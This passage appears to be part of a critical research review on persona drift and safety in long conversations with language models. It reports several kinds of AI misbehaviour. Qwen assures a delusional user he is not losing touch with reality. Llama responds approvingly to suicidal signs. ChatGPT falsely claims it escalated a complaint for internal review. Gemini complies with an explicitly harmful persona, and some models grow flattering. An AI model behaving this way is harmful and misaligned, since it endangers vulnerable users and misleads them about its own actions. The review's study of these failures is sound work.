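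DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, and their scores for negative emotion fell by almost three points. Gemini stayed nearly as sarcastic as it began. The cold persona became warmer in all three models, and its replies moved closer to the default replies partly because the default replies became less warm. DeepSeek-V3's two warmth scores each rose by 0.82 under the cold persona, but the distance between its cold and default replies shrank by 1.15, so its default replies must have become about 0.3 points less warm over the same conversations. The figures for the other two models imply a similar change.

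Attention decay alone does not explain these results well. Gemini received both prompts with the same scripts, yet one persona barely changed while the other faded noticeably. Reani and colleagues think the models return to their trained manner, and found that they did so faster on topics a provider might consider riskier. The sarcastic persona's distance from the default fell by 0.67 in conversations about entertainment and by 1.55 in those about finance, medicine and mental health. But the scripted user never reacts to being mocked, which may be part of the reason a model softens. The oldest messages also dropped out of the context in long conversations, so a reply at turn 100 does not reflect all the earlier ones.

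The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the models under test. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings for empathic language, but only 0.54 for anthropomorphism. Its anthropomorphism scores differed from the human average by 2 points on average, more than any change the study found on that scale. The rise in empathic language is therefore better evidence that the cold persona became warmer. The judge did not see the system prompt, but it saw example ratings chosen partly by persona and stage of the conversation, which may have given it hints. Such hints can't explain the whole decline in sarcasm, because the examples for Gemini's replies were chosen in the same way and its scores did not fall.

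In these conversations the models drifted towards their trained default, so the sarcastic persona's replies became less hostile. Whether drift makes a model safer depends on where it starts and which way it moves. Users are better off when a hostile persona fades, but not when the model stops following an instruction that forbids dangerous advice, which leaves them worse off. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, observed drift away from the default in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

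A lasting persona doesn't indicate that a model is safe, either. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues tried each model 100 times with an explicitly harmful persona and the same message about mental health. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the persona every time, and every attempt with DeepSeek-V3 ended in a block or an error. Gemini, which had stayed sarcastic the longest, complied every time. Because the test used only one message, it is weak evidence of how Gemini would respond to others.

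### Where conversations between models settle

When two models talk to each other, no human brings the conversation back to its subject. Ko and Geiping studied whether such conversations settle into stable sets of behaviours whatever the topic. They call these sets attractors, a term from dynamical systems.

They first had each of seven models debate a copy of itself for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They turned every reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the final replies, corrected for topic. The models' replies started out in a shared region and moved apart, each model towards a region of its own. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping calculated

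$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)} ,$$

where $W(A)$ is the mean squared distance of model $A$'s endpoints from their centre $\mu_A$, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the mean squared distance between an endpoint of $A$ and one of $B$. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's endpoints lie apart from those of its nearest neighbour.

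That threshold is too low, because the score can never fall below 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

for the nearest neighbour $B$. Two models whose endpoints were spread in exactly the same way would score 2, and a neighbour with widely scattered endpoints could push the score higher still. Their better evidence comes from the control runs: debates with new random seeds returned to similar regions, and the models still separated when they had neutral roles.

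The attractors also differ in style, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, scoring 0.33 for this compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Grok 4.1 argued back the most and agreed the least. Nemotron scored about 0.84 for both forcefulness and agreeableness. In debates between different models, partners picked up some of these habits. Claude Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they had with copies of themselves, and the partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

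Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its usual endpoint to its partner's. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way and Claude Haiku 27%. Random variation between runs would produce some apparent movement even if a model ignored its partner, so the changes in particular traits are firmer evidence of influence.

Ko and Geiping also describe a more dramatic case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely, about 90% or more of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns the other's positive tone slightly intensified. The debates showed no such general escalation. Without assigned sides, each model's stated opinion levelled off at a value typical of that model. With assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models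 tended to soften their positions, while Grok kept an extreme one.

When two models talk without a human steering them, their behavior therefore depends heavily on which models they are, and one model's habits can change the other's. An operator who tests each model only with a human or with a copy of itself would miss this. Ko and Geiping studied debating style and opinions, so their results don't show whether a willingness to answer harmful requests spreads the same way.

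Some of the mutual imitation may come from how software presents the conversation to each model. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) compared a standard transcript with one that labels every message as either the model's own or its partner's, keeping the wording and order the same. They asked a model playing a client about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured how much the meaning of its answers changed. With GPT-4o-mini, the labels reduced drift in the answers about emotions by 0.75 standard deviations. Human raters also found that the labels stopped one model from gradually mirroring the other. Since only the labels changed, confusion about who had said what must have caused part of the original drift.

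### A model of sudden tipping

The changes described so far are mostly gradual. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) attempts to predict a sudden switch from acceptable to undesirable output. It simplifies the whole model to one effective attention head and follows that head's internal vector. Every new word changes the mix of earlier text that the head draws on. If acceptable words lie close to an undesirable answer in the model's internal representation of meaning, each one can move the vector closer to that answer until the output switches.

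Their formula predicts whether a model will flip to bad output immediately, after a run of acceptable output, or never. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases on seven small, older open models, and that it works best when one good and one bad answer dominate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives the result as 18 of 19. The models are from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, and UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses* quotes Johnson as saying that some have billions of parameters.

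Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* gives an example in which the order of questions was enough to change GPT-2's answers. They were acceptable when a question about whether vaccines are bad came first, and worrying when it came last. But GPT-2 was never trained to act as an assistant or to refuse harmful requests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who was not involved in the research, objects that the formula leaves out safety training and reduces a huge system to one tiny part. Johnson replies that newer systems work by the same mechanical principles. Even if they do, the tests do not show whether the formula can predict when a model trained to refuse will stop refusing.

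### Reminding a model of its persona

If an assigned persona fades because the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, repeating the prompt should help. Leins and colleagues tested when to repeat it and what to repeat, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four LLM judges that had not seen the persona rated the latest segment on 18 ADHD symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

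The researchers compared three kinds of intervention. One was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, and another repeated the full persona. For the third, a separate model identified the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific instruction to correct them. Each intervention stayed in the student's context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, interventions followed the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the triggered schedule, they could follow any rating from the second to the sixth if the score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The table covers 1,200 conversations, 200 per row, and its last column compares how fast the scores fell after the interventions began.

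| Intervention | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Intervening only when the score dropped had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It typically took three to five interventions, compared with three on the fixed schedule, because the scores crossed the threshold so often. Repeating the full persona slowed the decline somewhat more than the short reminder did ($p = 0.008$). For the student with moderate ADHD, the short reminder had no statistically significant effect.

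The 87% for specific instructions probably overstates their advantage. The model that wrote the instructions could see the judges' ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so it could steer the student towards those symptoms. A fairer test would score the conversations with a different measure. Some of the decline may also reflect a change of subject, since a student who has already described a distracted morning in class has less reason to mention it again, and the friend's messages did not return to the symptoms.

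Even with specific instructions, the score fell by 7.7 points. The later decline of 0.32 points per rating over five intervals accounts for only 1.6 of those points. The other six or so were lost between the first and second ratings, before any of the schedules included a reminder.

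## Drift away from the Assistant persona in therapy and philosophy conversations

A chat model whose system prompt assigns no persona still plays the helpful Assistant that its developers trained it to be. Researchers then have no assigned description to compare its replies with, so Lu and colleagues used the model's activations to build a scale from the average of many role-played characters to the default Assistant. They tracked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) along this scale in simulated conversations. All three stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code, but moved away from it when the user talked about personal distress or pressed the model about its own nature.

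### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, which they drew up with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Some were human, such as an editor or a gamer, and others were not, such as a ghost or a hive. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 replies for each role. It also answered the questions as the Assistant, once without a system prompt and four times with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", giving another 1,200 replies.

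Models don't always take on a role completely. When told to be an economist, Qwen still explained that it was a language model developed under Alibaba. A judge model sorted the replies into full role-play, partial role-play (some of the character, but still an AI) and no role-play, and the researchers discarded the last group. They computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two, and they required at least ten replies for each. Each vector is the average of the model's activations at a middle layer over the tokens of the replies. Every role answered the same questions, so averaging removes much of what is specific to a question and keeps what the character's replies have in common. This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

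Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component has the largest variance, and each later one has the largest remaining variance at right angles to those before it. The activations have thousands of dimensions, but four components captured 70% of the variance between characters in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component had a similar meaning in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and ghosts, bards and leviathans towards the other. The correlations between models in how strongly each role lined up with this component were above 0.92. The later components had less in common. Gemma's second ran from informal to systematic characters, while those of Qwen and Llama ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager.

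The default Assistant lay almost at the end of the first component. If 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On the other nine of the top ten components it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, so nothing about it stood out there. This suggested that the main difference between characters is how much they resemble the Assistant. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation $d$ of the default replies minus the mean of the $R$ vectors for full role-play:

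$$v = d - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i .$$

At the middle layer, this vector and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in every model, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers recommend the subtraction vector over the first component because the first component may have a different meaning in a new model. For example, it did not clearly pick out the Assistant-like characters in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the tested models.

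An invented example in two dimensions shows how the scale works. Suppose the default Assistant is at $(5, 5)$, and the three roles are a consultant at $(4, 4)$, a pirate at $(-1, 3)$ and a ghost at $(0, -1)$. The mean of the roles is $(1, 2)$, so the axis is $(5,5) - (1,2) = (4, 3)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The projection of any activation $(x, y)$ onto the axis is $0.8x + 0.6y$.

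| Source of the activation (invented) | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Consultant | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Pirate | (−1, 3) | 1.0 |
| Ghost | (0, −1) | −0.6 |
| Reply at turn 1 | (4, 5) | 6.2 |
| Reply at turn 10 | (2, 3) | 3.4 |

Between turns 1 and 10, the model moved 2.8 units away from the Assistant, to a projection of 3.4. It is now closer to the average role's projection of 2.0 than to the default. A reply at $(5, -1)$ would also have a projection of 3.4, although it is five units away from the reply at turn 10, because the projection doesn't measure differences at right angles to the axis.

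Other tests support the interpretation of the axis. Vectors for the traits "transparent" and "grounded" pointed towards its Assistant end, while vectors for "enigmatic" and "subversive" pointed towards the opposite end. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end also made the models more willing to claim another identity, so the axis influences behaviour as well as reflecting it.

Some of the structure seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. The base version of Gemma, which has had only the initial training on text, produced nearly the same first three components, with similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But the base model was processing replies that the chat version had written, so the comparison shows that the base model represents the differences between those replies. It is weaker evidence of which characters the base model would produce by itself.

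A single linear direction is also a crude description of a persona. Lu and colleagues think some of the Assistant persona is probably nonlinear, and some is probably stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. Together, the components of their persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations across 18,777 replies from ordinary chats. Most of the remaining variance probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

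A change of subject could therefore register on the axis simply because its direction partly overlaps with the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study, built a similar axis from 40 neutral prompts that a user could address to either an assistant or a character such as a talking dog. When the study altered a model's activations, it used randomly chosen features to estimate how far a change would move along the axis because of the angle between them alone. Lu and colleagues' conversations have no comparable baseline.

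### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues compared drift across coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote descriptions of five users, and the model Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per user. One of the therapy users was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote late at night when no therapist was available. One of the philosophy users was a media artist who treated the exchange as collaborative world-building. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in all 400 conversations, so each tested model had 1,200 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt.

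The researchers averaged the activations at each turn across all conversations that reached it, then projected each average onto the axis. The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations and generally stayed in the Assistant's range. All three models ended up much further away in therapy and philosophy conversations, with all three simulated users. Gemma, however, also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the user wanted a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most in philosophy, less in therapy and least in writing.

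Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, says the models in these conversations steadily drifted away from the Assistant persona and began to role-play other characters. The projections are evidence of drift, but they can't identify a new character. Part of the gap between domains was there from the start. When the researchers repeated the measurement with the first principal component in place of the axis, scores in some therapy and philosophy conversations fell over time, while others started low. Scores in some writing conversations started low and then rose. A low score at turn 1 reflects the subject or the opening message, and only a further fall counts as drift.

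The user's mood alone does not seem to be enough to move a model away from the Assistant persona. Coding conversations stayed stable even though their topics also gave the simulated users feelings. In one, a student was anxious about a physics assignment because the teaching assistants' hours were packed and a partner was counting on the student. However, the simulated users were told to mention feelings only when this would get them better help.

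Those instructions may have exaggerated the drift. The model playing the user was told that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in its partner, and that it should be blunt and usually write no more than two sentences. With this aim, it may have pushed harder on its partner's identity than most people would. The same instructions applied to coding conversations, so they can't explain the difference between domains by themselves, but a discussion of machine consciousness offers far more opportunity to follow them than a question about code. People inspected every transcript for naturalness, and three different simulated users produced similar results, so a quirk of any one of them is an unlikely cause. Lu and colleagues still want a study with human users to confirm the drift.

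The averages could also have shifted because some conversations ended early. For example, a conversation that ended at turn 8 is missing from the average for turn 12. This is probably a small problem, because the simulated users were instructed to stop only as a last resort, and the roughly 15,000 user messages per model average about 12 or 13 per conversation.

A larger limitation is that the researchers tested only three models, all with open weights, because reading activations requires access to a model's internals. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering (the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode). It is still unknown whether the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude drift in the same conversations.

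### What the latest message explains

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted every user message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They then fitted two ridge regressions, which are linear models that keep their weights small to avoid overfitting. One predicted the position $p_t$ of the reply to the message, and the other predicted the change from the previous reply, $\Delta_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$. The measure of success was

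$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. An $R^2$ of 0 means that the regression does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is always right. The 53% to 77% of variance in position mentioned earlier is an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, depending on the model, and the 10% for the change is an $R^2$ of 0.10.

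Four kinds of messages led to positions far from the Assistant: those that pressed the model to reflect on itself (for example, by accusing it of "still hedging"), demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for writing in a specific voice, or disclosed something painful. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant. A position far from the Assistant can be appropriate, for example when the user has asked for writing in a rough, ironic voice.

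The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. The claim about the latest message is well supported, but they pooled all four domains. Some of the predictive power must therefore come from differences between domains, such as between coding questions and questions about consciousness, and the message may predict less within a single domain.

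The second half does not follow from the low figure for the change. Suppose that a model has no memory, and that its position is always 8 after a question about a task and 2 after a message about feelings. Both kinds of message are equally common, and nine messages in ten are of the same kind as the one before. The latest message then explains all of the variance in position. But a message about feelings usually follows another one and causes no change. Only one in ten follows a task question and causes a drop of 6, so the average change after a message about feelings is −0.6. After a task question it is +0.6. The latest message therefore explains 0.36 of the total variance of 3.6 in the change, an $R^2$ of 0.10.

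This imaginary model matches the observed figure without any influence from earlier turns, but a model with a long memory could match it too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to include the earlier turns in the regression, or send the message from turn 12 in a fresh conversation and compare the positions of the two replies.

### Whether "drift" is the right word

The models' positions changed between earlier and later turns, so they drifted in the sense defined at the start. The regression gives little support for the idea, which the word "drift" also suggests, that something builds up inside the model. The result fits at least as well with a model that responds to each message in turn while the conversation moves to more intimate or stranger subjects.

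A user who receives a warm, searching reply at turn 4 may confide more at turn 5, and that message then draws a reply further from the Assistant persona. The model thus contributes to its own drift by influencing what the user writes, but a regression on the latest message attributes the whole effect to that message. The researchers could have measured how much of the effect remained by replaying the same user messages after more reserved replies.

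One of their case studies suggests that both the latest message and the earlier conversation affect the model. The user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who arranged insider trading, and its position moved far from the Assistant persona. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the normal range. Even then, Qwen refused a request about fake passports in only half of the reruns, so the earlier role still had some influence.

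*Model vs. User* (2026) found a related pattern in the values that models express. The researchers kept the user's first message the same in every condition and tracked the rest of the conversation. Even without steering, the models expressed a value strongly in the first reply and more mildly later, moving closer to what the user favoured. In one test, the researchers steered the model and the user towards opposite sides of a trade-off between self-direction and security. The model's side prevailed on average in all three models tested, but an average over the conversation hides how its lead changed. Between the first and last turns, the lead shrank by 1.96 points in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama 70B, but grew by 0.29 in the smaller Llama 8B. "Accommodation" may be a better name for this pattern than "drift", because the models mostly moved towards the user's position.

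Ko and Geiping cite an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that training leaves the Assistant a loosely defined fictional character, and that the model fills in the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, the character might be most stable where training supplies many similar examples, as it presumably does for coding, and least stable in conversations about what it is like to be a model. This would fit the differences in drift between domains, but Lu and colleagues did not compare how much training data each domain had.

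### Conversations that went wrong

Lu and colleagues also followed individual conversations in which a person or a model played a vulnerable user. In one, the user insisted that Qwen was conscious and came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but later, after the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In a second conversation, a user confided a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised to be with them forever instead of encouraging other contact. In a third, Llama grew romantically close to a distressed user and responded approvingly to signs of suicidal thoughts.

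In all three conversations, the model's position fell or stayed low as its replies became more harmful. This alone doesn't show that the shift caused the harm, because the replies were intimate or mystical and the low position may just reflect that. Better evidence that the shift helped cause the harm is that the replies were safer when the researchers replayed the user's messages while keeping the activations near the Assistant's normal range. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often such failures occur.

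### A display of six traits

Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia released a demonstration in which users can watch a model's position on the Assistant Axis while they chat. That position is a single number, so it can't show whether the model is being flattering or cold. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tracked six traits separately: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They then tested whether seeing the scores helps people judge a chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B.

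Each trait's vector was built from pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and the other for detachment. Llama answered 40 questions under both prompts in each of five pairs, which gave 400 replies per trait, and a judge model removed those that did not express the intended trait. The vector $v$ is the average activation of the remaining replies with the trait minus the average of those with its opposite. Toxicity and sycophancy needed a second attempt with more replies and a stronger judge, partly because Llama kept refusing.

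During a conversation, the score is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message. Lu and colleagues averaged over the finished reply, whereas this score is available before the reply begins. Dividing by the squared length expresses the result in multiples of $v$, which makes different traits easier to compare. With the vector $(4, 3)$ and the activation $(2, 3)$ from the earlier example, the score is $17/25 = 0.68$. The researchers then rescaled the scores using the extremes they had seen in simulated conversations, so that each trait runs from −1 to 1.

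To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, then checked whether the scores rose with the requested level. A straight line fitted the scores with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 for all six traits. The researchers had chosen the layer that gave the best fit on these same prompts, which slightly inflates the $R^2$. Three people also rated a tenth of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

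The scores therefore track how strongly a system prompt instructs the model to show a trait. A second check is more relevant to drift, which arises from the conversation. In this check, simulated users sent messages designed to elicit one trait at a time. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, and those meant to elicit toxicity raised the toxicity score by 0.24. The sycophancy score rose by only 0.06, either because the messages didn't make the model sycophantic or because the score didn't detect it.

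The user study had 246 participants. Each chatted with two chatbots for ten minutes, one with a plain assistant persona and one with a bolder persona willing to role-play, in random order. Nobody saw any scores in the first session. In the second, 81 participants again saw none and 85 saw a chart of the six traits computed from the system prompt, which never changed. The other 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, along with a history of each trait and a cue that pointed out the largest change. Participants rated the traits before chatting, from the system prompt, and again afterwards. The researchers calculated each person's error as

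$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} (\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2},$$

with ratings and scores both between −1 and 1.

Without a display, talking to the chatbot did not help participants predict the model. In the first session, their average error, measured against the average scores of the conversation, rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 afterwards for the assistant persona and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-play persona. Participants who never saw a display also became more confident in their ability to predict the model, while those who saw one did not.

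Seeing either display reduced the error of the final ratings by 0.36 standard deviations compared with no display ($p = 0.008$). On the researchers' main measure, which compared ratings with the average score over the conversation, the updating display reduced error by 0.32 standard deviations more than the fixed chart ($p = 0.037$). The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant when ratings were compared with the starting or final scores. The displays helped mainly with the role-play persona, whose scores moved slightly more from message to message. The researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the advantage of the updating display needs replication. They also tested its chart, history and cues only together, so any one of these could be responsible.

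The updating display improved participants' judgments of a conversation that had already taken place. These results do not show that it also helps people predict what a model will do next, because participants made all their predictions before the chat, when both groups with a display had only the chart for the system prompt.

A deeper problem is that the "correct" answers are the same activation scores the display shows people. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine many turns into one judgment, so they could not simply copy an answer. This is true, but people who have watched a number for ten minutes will probably still give ratings closer to its average, even if the number describes the replies poorly. Ratings of the same replies by people who had not seen the scores would provide an independent standard.

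One participant asked the role-play chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, and mostly ignored the display. The participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the activation score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat this as a large error by the participant, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive on the surface. If the replies really were kind, the participant judged the chatbot's behaviour correctly and the score failed to detect the kindness.

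## Safety behaviour turn by turn in conversations about distress

ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but gives an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. Since a model's weights don't change during a conversation, the company must mean that training has less influence on later replies.

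OpenAI has since announced plans to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, because such models follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. In October it described an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

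These figures compare an old model with a new one, so they don't show how either model's replies change during a conversation. A reliability of 95% in long conversations could be a fall from, say, 99% in short ones, or no fall at all. It also can't be read as a rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Georgetown Law has criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

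OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates to address risk that emerges over time. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, so we can't tell from this figure how safe the late replies now are.

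### Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks had a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted nearly a month and ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

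When Brooks realised these claims were false, he told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and a few hours later said it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether automatic flags exist. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. Its first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

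The transcripts show a failure that lasted weeks, but they can't show that the length of the conversation caused it. Brooks's own messages changed along the way, partly in response to what ChatGPT told him, and the case became known because it went badly. Some of the failures may not require a long conversation. A model that lacks accurate information about its own features might claim in its first reply to have escalated a complaint. Sending Brooks's request in a new conversation would test this.

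### What an average over ten turns conceals

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in shorter, scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios about mental health or companionship, each with ten fixed user messages. Each model went through every scenario five times, which gave 2,100 replies in total. An LLM judge read each reply with the conversation before it and scored it from 1 to 10 on six qualities. One was crisis detection, which means recognising signs of danger and responding appropriately.

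In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's mean crisis-detection score was 6.76, which suggests mediocre replies throughout. At turns 2 and 3, however, while the teenager was first disclosing the self-harm, the score was only 3.6. Over ten turns the conversation's average is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} S_t ,$$

so a mean of 6.76 corresponds to a total of 67.6. Two turns at 3.6 contribute 7.2 of this, which leaves 60.4 for the other eight, or 7.55 each. The average treats a good reply at turn 9 as making up for a bad one at turn 2, but a teenager who gets a poor response to a first disclosure may not stay until turn 9.

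The low of 3.6 is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3. GPT-4o failed to recognise the crisis in two of the runs. Two scores of 0 and three of 6, for example, would give that average and standard deviation. (The scale officially starts at 1, but Keeman and Keeman report that some runs scored 0 to 1.) Averaging over scenarios also hides the problem. Across all 14 scenarios, the models scored highest in the first three turns and lowest at turns 6 and 7, so a summary by stage would make early disclosures look like the safest part.

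The table shows crisis-detection scores at the points where the two models differed most clearly.

| Scenario | Turn | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, user aged 17 | 2–3 | 3.6 | at least 7.8 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Anxiety after losing a job | 8 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Lonely retiree | 8 | 4.0 | 9.9 |

Only some of these results look like the decline that OpenAI described. In the two scenarios about self-harm and suicide, GPT-4o began badly and improved as the danger became more explicit. With the lonely retiree, its score fell from 10.0 at turn 1 to 4.0 at turn 8, but the task had also become harder, because the first message contained no crisis and the later ones hinted at isolation and dependence on the chatbot. GPT-5-mini scored high on the same messages, so a model could pick up the hints, but GPT-4o might have done no better if the same hints had come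 at the start of a conversation.

GPT-5-mini was safer than GPT-4o in some respects, but it scored lower on advice safety (9.28 overall, compared with 9.70), which penalises harmful advice and advice that should come from a professional. In another scenario, where a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, o4-mini averaged 5.84 for advice safety but scored between 3 and 4 from turn 4 to turn 7. Keeman and Keeman suggest counting how many turns in a row a model gives unsafe advice before it recovers. Unlike an average, this would distinguish four consecutive bad replies from four scattered ones.

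The individual scores are uncertain. The average of 3.6 comes from five replies with a standard deviation of 3.3, so its standard error is about 1.5 points. The study produced 140 such averages for each model and quality, so the lowest are probably low partly by chance. The scoring system belongs to a company that the first author founded, and the researchers have not yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings.

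### Simulated users who look for failures

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the user, because scripted messages can't show how a distressed person would react to a poor reply. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each of nine chatbots talked to all 30 users three times, for up to ten turns each time. An LLM judge rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

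The replies tended to become more concerning as conversations went on, most sharply with users prone to mania or psychosis. The 810 conversations fell into four patterns: some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some worsened after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered.

Part of the rise comes from the design. The simulated user had instructions to plan messages likely to produce a safety failure, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. Failed conversations therefore tend to stop at their worst point. But the averages for later turns exclude conversations that ended after an early failure, so those turns may look safer than they otherwise would.

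Two further experiments give better evidence about causes. Both started from the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more. In one, the researchers replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot reply again. The new reply was much less concerning than one generated from the original message. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning by an average of 0.41 points over the next five turns, with no clear sign that the benefit was fading.

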